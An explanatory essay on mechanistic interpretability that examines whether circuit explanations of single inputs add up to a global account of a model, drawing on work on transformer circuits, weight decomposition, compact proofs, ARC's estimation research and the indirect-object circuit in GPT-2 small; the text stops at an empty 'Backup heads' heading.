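# From explaining single inputs to understanding a whole model: what circuit analysis has and has not shown

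## What a circuit explains: one input, one task or the whole model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights or parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Anyone who has the weights can read their exact values, but can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the model completes one sentence with "Paris" and another with "Rome". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the model's procedure from its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

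In circuit analysis, researchers choose a behaviour, look for the internal parts of the model that produce it, and draw the connections between those parts. The resulting diagram is a circuit. How much it explains depends on which inputs it covers. It may account for the model's behaviour on one sentence, its average behaviour over a few hundred similar sentences, or its behaviour on anything a user might type. Researchers call all of these circuits.

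### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the parts of the model exchange information.

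Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by matrix multiplication. Multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights therefore gives a single matrix of "virtual weights", which measures how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component that do a transformer's computing, move information from one token position to another. Each head has two separable halves. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from them and how that changes the prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The likely next word is "Sally", which a transformer can predict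 with two heads. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer attends to the position recorded as following "Aunt", which holds "Sally", and raises the probability of "Sally". Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head. They found several in a two-layer model, and these heads still attended to the right positions when the input was a repeated string of random tokens, with no grammar or meaning.

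The other kind of part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a set of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which typically suppresses low values. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of the 2021 framework's worked examples because they had had much less success understanding them.

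### Neurons, features and superposition

MLP blocks are hard to explain because a neuron is often a poor unit of explanation. The classic demonstration is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It found many neurons with a clear job, such as detecting curves at a certain angle, but also a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they have several unrelated meanings. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can tell them apart.

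Olah and colleagues observed how one of these mixtures arises. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. It works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, and because an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Signals along nearly perpendicular directions do interfere slightly with one another.

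Researchers therefore looked for a better unit, the feature. The 2020 essay defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the values the layer computes on a given input), or equivalently a weighted combination of neurons. More recent work finds such directions by training an auxiliary network under a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given input. Each active unit should then stand for one concept. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

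### Circuits and activation patching

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them in the original network. Ameisen and colleagues note that the term is now used more loosely, and that many papers call any subgraph of components a circuit if its edges have strengths computed from some attribution or intervention. This change affects a circuit's scope, because weights are the same on every input, while attributions and interventions are measured on particular inputs and may give different results on others.

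The usual intervention is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The clean run processes this prompt and saves every activation. The corrupt run processes a version without the relevant signal, for instance with a third name in place of the second "John". The patch run repeats one of the two prompts but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other run. The component was necessary for that prompt if a corrupt value makes the model fail in the clean run, and it was sufficient to carry the signal if a clean value restores the right answer in the corrupt run. Strictly, each result applies only to that pair of prompts, and the choice of corruption can change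 which components appear to matter.

### Three scopes

Write f(x) for the model's output on input x, and f<sub>C</sub>(x) for its output when researchers keep only the parts in C and replace the rest with neutral values. Three claims are then easy to confuse:

- Per input: for every x there is a small circuit C(x) such that f<sub>C(x)</sub>(x) ≈ f(x).
- Task level: there is one small circuit C such that f<sub>C</sub>(x) is close to f(x) on average over a chosen set of prompts D.
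- Global: there is one description of parts and connections that, for every x, accounts for how the model gets from x to f(x).

A global claim about a model does not follow from per-input claims. Every input may have a circuit that explains the model's behavior on it without any single circuit explaining the behavior on all inputs, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening them all.

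Task-level circuits sit between the two, and they have a standard recipe, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out formally. For each prompt in D, the researcher computes a score for every edge in the model, then averages the scores over all prompts and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, usually 80% or more, on a measure called faithfulness:

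faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for a chosen wrong one, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every part knocked out. A circuit that matches M gets 1, and one that does no better than ∅ gets 0. Values can fall outside that range because a circuit sometimes does better than M or worse than ∅. The averages are taken over the prompts in D, so a value of 1 doesn't guarantee that the circuit matches the model on prompts outside D or on any single prompt in it.

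Formal work on explaining classifiers makes the same distinction for input variables rather than internal parts. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a set of input variables is a local sufficient reason for an input x if fixing those variables at their values in x determines the output, whatever values the other variables take. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every x. For example, a function of two variables might return 1 if either is 1 and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), either variable alone determines the output, but only the set containing both is sufficient at every input.

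### A model with two routes

A part can matter to the whole model even though it is dispensable on each individual input. For example, a model might consist of a copier, a table and a switch. Each prompt gives a cue word, then a letter paired with a digit, then the letter again, and the model must answer with a digit. The right answer is the digit from the prompt if the cue is "copy", and the digit the model memorised for that letter in training if the cue is "recall". The copier outputs the digit from the prompt, the table outputs the memorised digit, and the switch cancels whichever output the cue doesn't call for.

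Suppose the memorised digit for k is 3 and for m is 7. On "copy, k 7, k" the copier outputs 7, the table outputs 3, the switch cancels the 3, and the answer is 7. On "recall, m 5, m" the copier outputs 5, the table outputs 7, the switch cancels the 5, and the answer is again 7, this time from the table.

Every prompt has a perfect circuit with only one part. The copier alone still gives 7 on the copy prompt, and the table alone gives 7 on the recall prompt. But the copier alone gives 5 on the recall prompt, and the table alone gives 3 on the copy prompt. If we keep both but remove the switch, the two digits tie. If we keep the switch with only one route, the model gives no answer on half the prompts. Only all three parts together work on every prompt. If a researcher merged a thousand of these smallest one-prompt circuits, the result would omit the switch, which selects the route, and would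 fail on every prompt where the two digits differ.

Averages don't solve this problem, because they depend on the mix of prompts in D. If D holds 90 copy prompts and 10 recall prompts, again with differing digits, the copier alone gets 90 of the 100 right. If the proportions are reversed, it gets only 10 right, though the model hasn't changed.

Trained networks do have this structure. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task very like the one above, with one cue for copying from the prompt and another for answering from a memorised mapping. By ablating (removing) components, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. In a natural example, InceptionV1 keeps one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored one for dog heads that face right over several layers, each inhibiting the other, and then joins them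 in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases" and remark that the network could have managed with something much less sophisticated.

Large language models raise a subtler problem, which Rai and colleagues demonstrated on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. A circuit found on addition alone, with 5% of the model's edges, had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The boxes circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The same search on an even mixture of both tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. It shared 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with the addition circuit only and 55% with the boxes circuit only. Merging worked better here than in the three-part model, since the joint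 circuit reproduces both behaviours. But its score doesn't show that it contains two largely separate mechanisms, and someone who mistook the mixture for a single task would have reported a single mechanism.

The copier, the table and the switch are all stable structures in a model's weights, which do not change from prompt to prompt, yet the smallest circuit still differs between prompts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) makes a reasonable case that the worry about scope is misplaced, because circuits are stable structures in the weights and the components that pick out the indirect object in a sentence are the same for Mary and John as for Alice and Bob. But this stability doesn't establish whether a given behaviour has one route or several, which has to be tested by experiment.

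An explanation can also be accurate but useless, whether it covers one input or the whole model. For single inputs, one could invent a separate component for each input that outputs the model's answer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such a lookup table would fit every example perfectly and reveal nothing about the network. For the whole model, the complete list of weights is accurate for every input, but researchers already had it when they started. A global account is therefore useful only if a reader can understand its units and connections.

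### Four generations of method

Researchers have searched for circuits in four main ways since 2021. At first they traced attention heads by hand, patching one component at a time. From 2023, algorithms such as ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, automated the work by removing the edges that affect the output least. Dunefsky and colleagues, among others, then replaced whole components with learned features. They used transcoders, which are sparse auxiliary networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues extended that work with attribution graphs, which use transcoders whose features can write to all later layers.

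| Generation | Unit | Connection | Scope | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads traced by hand | Attention head or MLP block | One component reads what another wrote to the residual stream | One task, on prompts the researchers chose | Patch or remove components; test whether the rest suffice |
| Automated search | The same | An edge with a large measured or estimated effect on the output | One task, averaged over a prompt set | Faithfulness score, usually on held-out prompts |
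| Feature circuits | Feature learned by a sparse auxiliary network | Contribution of one feature to another | One prompt, plus some weights that hold on all | Error of the auxiliary network; human reading of the features |
| Attribution graphs | Feature active on the prompt, input token, error term or output | Linear contribution, with attention patterns held fixed | One prompt | Perturb features in the original model; measure how much influence the graph leaves unexplained |

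The units of circuit analysis have become far smaller. GPT-2 Small, often studied in component-level work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, while the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The scope has also narrowed, from a task to a single prompt. The two trends are connected, because attention patterns change with the prompt and attribution graphs get their clean, additive connections by freezing the patterns from one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the simplified model behind each graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve closely around one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

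A prompt-level graph can still be the better explanation of its prompt. Readers learn little from seeing a head in a diagram if it takes part in dozens of unrelated behaviours, but they learn a good deal from seeing a feature for "say a sport". Finer resolution is not evidence of wider scope, though, and the table gives some reason to suspect that researchers have given up scope to gain resolution.

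### The goal

Researchers have wanted larger explanations since the circuits programme began. Olah and colleagues presented their 2020 essay as an introduction to a kind of cell biology for neural networks. They argued that true statements about a whole network are very hard to make, while statements about a small subgraph can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited. For the curve detectors, they also set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that statements about circuits are far smaller in scope than statements about a model's behaviour, but hoped that, with enough effort, the large statements could be broken down into small ones.

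Elhage and colleagues extended circuit analysis to transformers and explained one very simple kind as a whole. A transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP blocks can be written as a sum of separate paths from input to output, and researchers can read its behaviour, including some of its mistakes, off the resulting matrices. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because it stores the choice of where to look separately from the choice of what to output. Researchers can therefore predict behaviour on inputs nobody had picked out beforehand, which a circuit traced on one prompt does not let them do. Yet with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single such matrix has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they understood the model as one understands a giant linear regression, with no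 mystery left about the algorithm but far too much of it to hold in one's head. They wrote that full reverse engineering of large models was still a very long way off.

Four years later, Ameisen and colleagues stated the aim most explicitly. They write that the "North Star" of circuit research is an object with "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They concede that their own work falls short of this because an attribution graph is valid only locally. Bushnaq and colleagues, who decompose a model's weights instead of its activations, sketch a way to get from local explanations to a global one. They would start with explanations of single inputs, combine them into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing a bracket, and widen those accounts until they cover the whole model. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they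 do not yet know whether its parts are robust enough for the explanations to be combined this way.

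## Theory: when explanations of single inputs add up to a general one

Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights θ as a sum of components, θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> + …, and for each input, they pick out the few components the network needs to produce its output. An example with three inputs is enough to show how one would build the lookup table they warn against, and where it fails.

### Three inputs and a lookup table

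Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 1). It multiplies each of its two input numbers by the matching weight and adds the results, so it computes sums: (1, 2) gives 3, (2, 1) gives 3 and (2, 2) gives 4. Now invent one component for each of these inputs:

- A = (3, 0), for the input (1, 2). It gives 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3.
- B = (0, 3), for the input (2, 1). It gives 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3.
- C = (2, 0), for the input (2, 2). It gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4.

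We add a leftover component, D = (−4, −2), so that the four components sum to the model's true weights, and we declare D unimportant on every input. Each input now has a single-component explanation that reproduces the output exactly, but none of the components adds the two numbers. On the new input (5, 1), where the model gives 6, A gives 15, B gives 3 and C gives 10. We could choose A, B and C from the model's outputs alone, without its weights.

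A sensible decomposition of the same model is P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1), one component per weight. The three inputs above need both components. The input (5, 0) needs only P, and (0, 4) needs only Q.

### The joining condition

The lookup table passes an obvious test. On the input (1, 2), we can remove B, C and D together and still get 3 from A. If we remove nothing, the weights are (1, 1) again and the answer is also 3. But if we remove only C and D, A and B together have weights (3, 3), and the answer is 9.

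Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ask for more. It must be possible to remove the unimportant components in any combination, or to remove any of them in part, without changing the output. Write S(x) for the set of components that are important on input x, and r<sub>i</sub> for the fraction of an unimportant component i that stays in the model. The condition is:

f(x | Σ<sub>i∈S(x)</sub> θ<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>i∉S(x)</sub> r<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>) ≈ f(x | θ), for every choice of r<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1

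Explanations of different inputs can then be joined. Let S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> be the important sets for x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. For x<sub>1</sub>, set r<sub>i</sub> = 1 for the components that are in S<sub>2</sub> but not in S<sub>1</sub>, and r<sub>i</sub> = 0 for the rest. The condition becomes:

f(x<sub>1</sub> | Σ<sub>i∈S<sub>1</sub>∪S<sub>2</sub></sub> θ<sub>i</sub>) ≈ f(x<sub>1</sub> | θ)

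The same step with the roles exchanged gives the result for x<sub>2</sub>, so the joined set produces the right output on both inputs. This works for any number of inputs, and the error on each stays within the same tolerance because the condition covers every choice of r<sub>i</sub>. P and Q meet the condition, and together they give 5 on (5, 0) and 4 on (0, 4).

The condition also fixes the problem in the example of the model with a copier, a table and a switch. On a copy prompt, the copier alone now fails the test, because the two digits tie when the table is kept and the switch is removed. The important set must therefore also include the switch. On a recall prompt, the important set is the table and the switch. Together, the two sets now contain all three parts of the model.

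The condition guarantees the right output but not a readable account. If we join the sets for every input, we get all the components the model ever uses, and someone still has to work out what they do together. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their method looks for short descriptions of the weights in use on an input, which they call only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

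### Why the full condition is too strict

In a model that stores many circuits in superposition, the circuits that an input doesn't use still disturb the output slightly. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each push the output up or down by 0.01 at random. Most of the pushes cancel, and their total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the circuit in use contributes 20, this hardly matters. But if we remove every idle circuit that pushes down, the remaining 5,000 or so idle circuits add about 50, which is far more than the circuit in use contributes. With N idle circuits of strength ε, the typical disturbance grows like ε√N and the worst case like εN/2.

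The condition covers every combination, including this one. If we enforced it strictly, thousands of idle circuits would count as important, and the explanation of a single input would list much of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call such circuits unimportant. They grant that the idle circuits are somewhat involved, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. But that description is far shorter, and it fails only for very specific removals on very specific inputs.

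The compromise is to search for the single combination that does the most damage across a whole batch of inputs. Random disturbances differ from input to input, so a combination tuned to one input does little harm to the others, whereas a real defect in the decomposition shows up on many inputs at once. This fits the way people would use the components. Someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology would accept an occasional odd answer but not a general change in its behaviour on other subjects.

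The paper does not establish how much robustness is enough for explanations to add up. It suggests starting from the removals people will want to make in practice and the inputs they will care about. Its decomposition survives a short search for damaging combinations but not a long one.

### Many explanations that pass

Joining explanations also requires researchers to have settled on one set of parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to list the candidates. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

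They searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for every subnetwork that still gave the right answers with everything else removed. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the second, they began with an algorithm that builds XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could stand for each gate. A match counted only if replacing the neurons' values with values from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

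Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one reading under the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

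XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, and each of the 85 circuits gets all four right. So even requiring an explanation to cover every input doesn't narrow the choice to one.

A correct global account can still exist, because the network has one set of weights and carries out one sequence of operations on each input. Several circuits may pass the test because the network computes the answer redundantly, and a full account would then include the redundancy. The circuit test is also the weak one, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, and the lookup table passes it too. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard: an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In their experiments, preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation.

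Passing the usual tests is therefore poor evidence that an explanation describes the mechanism. This is a problem for building a global account out of explanations of single inputs. Two researchers may each have an explanation that passes but gives the same neuron a different role, and they can't use the tests to decide which to keep when they try to combine their work.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. The reply seems right for explanations that make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, but success on a test set doesn't show that they do. It is also unclear how far the toy results carry over to language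 models. Language models are much larger than the toy networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform many more tasks, which may reduce it.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing how well we understand a model by using that understanding to prove a guarantee about its accuracy. This test doesn't depend on choosing parts to remove. Suppose we want to guarantee that a model is right on at least a certain share of its possible inputs. We can always run it on every input and count the correct answers, but if we know how the model works, we may be able to prove a similar guarantee with far less computation. The length of the proof and the tightness of the guarantee then measure how much of the model we have understood.

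They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation is silent about some part of the model, the proof has to assume the worst about it. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used the mechanism to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern:

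| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Dimensions left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths from input to output | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention grows with a number's size | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Quadratic in attention | Also a cheap approximation of the attention weights | 2<sup>21</sup> | 31.6% | 2<sup>12</sup> |

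The last column counts the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions about the model's structure.

The cubic proof reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues use the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average to show that if the model is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on the original. For the list 50, 12, 31, 20, it is enough to check lists made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by a quarter, because its approximations of the model are close but not exact and the proof must allow for the difference.

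A better explanation can give a tighter guarantee without a longer proof. In some of the models, a single direction representing a number's size came closer to capturing the whole pattern of attention than in others. Proofs that relied on this simplification gave tighter guarantees for those models at the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, whatever method produced it. An explanation that only listed the answers would save no time, because checking the list would take as long as brute force.

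The main obstacle is error that has no known structure. In the single-layer model that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention pattern is the product of several weight matrices, and replacing that product with its one main direction loses very little. They also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, and because they knew no reason for the errors to cancel, their proof had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

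As with superposition, a worst case that almost never occurs dominates the calculation. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing proofs with estimates that hold in typical cases.

### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to produce such estimates. In November 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. In the time that 1/ε² runs take, the estimate's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what random sampling achieves. ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation makes this possible for any network, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle.

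The estimate must be "mechanistic", a term ARC does not formally define. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs that we try. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because we have no reason to think the other inputs resemble these. It could be 1 only if we had an explanation of why the network always returns 1. Circuit analysts who generalise from a handful of prompts are assuming, as sampling does, that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

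ARC's first version of the principle also allowed a lookup table, because the explanation could contain the average that the estimator was supposed to work out. To prevent this, ARC required good answers to questions drawn at random from a family of questions about the network, so that an explanation can't succeed by storing one answer.

This kind of understanding would be most valuable for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about three million runs in total.

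In May 2026 ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success for networks with random weights. The method describes the inputs by their cumulants (means, variances, covariances and higher-order statistics of the same kind) and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before, without ever running the network. To reach an error of ε in a network of fixed depth and n neurons wide, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer on real hardware because ARC had made no serious effort to optimise it. It sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when they were a hundred times too small for sampling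 to detect with the same amount of computation.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over all inputs from its weights alone. In that sense it offers a global account, which circuit analysis does not. But the networks were untrained. The method assumes that activations follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and tracks the simplest departures from that shape. Training can make much more complicated departures important, and the method cannot identify which ones. The paper also lists as unsolved very deep networks, narrow networks, and inputs known only through examples, which include ordinary text.

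*The Weights Already Know* (Henry, 2026), a security engineer's blog post about a draft study of 1,569 small trained networks, gives a rough measure of the gap. Formulas of this type were off by a few percent on random networks 32 layers deep, and by more than 80% halfway through trained ones. A correction fitted to the trained networks reduced the error in the middle layers by a factor of 7 to 12 but failed on half-trained networks outside the fitted set. The study covers only one architecture and easy tasks, but its result is what would be expected from ARC's reasoning.

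ARC's attempts on trained networks show that the difficulty starts with very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, presents tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, and counts a network as explained only when the explanation yields a good estimate of its accuracy. For a network with 10 parameters, a few calculations on the weights predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

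ARC has not managed the same for a network with 432 parameters. Five of the network's 16 hidden neurons are readable. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, against 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the descriptions of the readable five are approximate, with errors that ARC had not worked out how to handle. Correct accounts of several parts and a working imitation did not give ARC an estimate of how often the trained network is right.

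In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest for estimating the outputs of random networks. Its announcement still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". An ARC researcher wrote the same month that the organisation did not fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

ARC expects that even a successful explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and it intends such explanations to be used by an algorithm. They could cover every input and help predict rare failures, but they would not be made of the interpretable units that Ameisen and colleagues hope for.

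## Case studies by hand: one behaviour, or one attention head

GPT-2 small has more than a hundred million parameters, and ARC has yet to account for a network with 432 parameters. Researchers who study a real language model by hand therefore explain only part of it. They can trace one behaviour through all the heads involved, or study what a single head does across as much text as possible. A grammatical task in GPT-2 small is a much-studied example of the first approach. A later study took the second approach with one of the heads involved in that task.

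### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They filled 15 templates with common first names, places and objects, and measured the gap between the scores (logits) that the model gives the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a gap of that size makes one name about 35 times as likely as the other. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They chose the task partly because a person can state a simple procedure for it, which makes it a favourable case for circuit analysis.

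They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which works like activation patching except that the replaced activation reaches only one chosen destination. To test whether a head affects the output directly, for example, they gave it its activation from a prompt with three unrelated names and held every other head at its original activation. If the gap between the names shrank, the head had been writing useful information directly to the output. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and continued towards the input.

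Three heads near the end of the model raised the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues named them name movers, because they attend to a name and copy it. To test the copying, they passed the model's internal representation of a name through each head's output-value weights. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other late heads, the negative name movers, lowered the score of whatever name they attended to.

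The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These attend mostly to the second "John" and write a signal that makes the name movers attend less to that name. The signal carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these two parts by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. If each part counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, the difference between the two names' logits is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, so position has the larger effect.

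The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John", and induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, attend to the token just after it. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, induction heads copied the token they found. Here their output instead serves as a pointer to the repeated name, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

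The circuit amounts to a three-step algorithm: find the names in the text so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. It has 26 heads in seven classes, including a group of backup heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for such a circuit. To test faithfulness, they replaced each attention output outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the template, but not the information about which name is repeated. The remaining circuit had a gap of 3.10, 87% of the full model's.

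A circuit can do well on this test and still omit a mechanism that the model uses. For example, a model might contain two separate circuits, each of which is enough to produce the answer, so either one alone is faithful. The completeness test checks for such omissions by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing what is left. If K contains every head in the circuit that the researcher found, nothing is left of that circuit, but the model can still produce the answer with the other one.

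When K was a random set of heads or one of the seven classes, the circuit and the model stayed close. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what the heads had in common. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same difference between typical and worst-case removals when they decomposed weights.

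Minimality required each head to change the score in at least one setting, even if only after other heads were removed. Every head changed it by at least 1% of its original value, which is a lenient threshold.

The faithfulness score was the least informative of the three. Wang and colleagues assembled a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads and with fewer of the heads that detect repetition, and it matched the model's average about as well as the full circuit did. Random removals showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, although the worst-case search found similarly large mismatches for both circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also finds that the score depends strongly on how parts of the model are removed. It points out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole nodes.

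All of the tests left the MLP blocks intact. In separate experiments, removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of these left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route the names, but what the MLP blocks contribute remains unexplained.

The three-step algorithm is also less well supported than the list of heads. It gives no answer when both names occur twice, but *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-2 small usually still picks the right name.

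Models with the same behaviour can also have different circuits. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of three S-inhibition heads was enough. This doesn't contradict the count of 26, because three heads can carry the information about which name to choose while others detect the repetition and copy the name. But in ten training runs of another language model, differing only in random seed, one run carried the answer to a task in a single head and another needed five, with accuracies of 99% and 97% respectively. A circuit found by hand in one model is evidence about that model, and researchers have to check whether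 even a retrained copy works the same way.

### Backup heads

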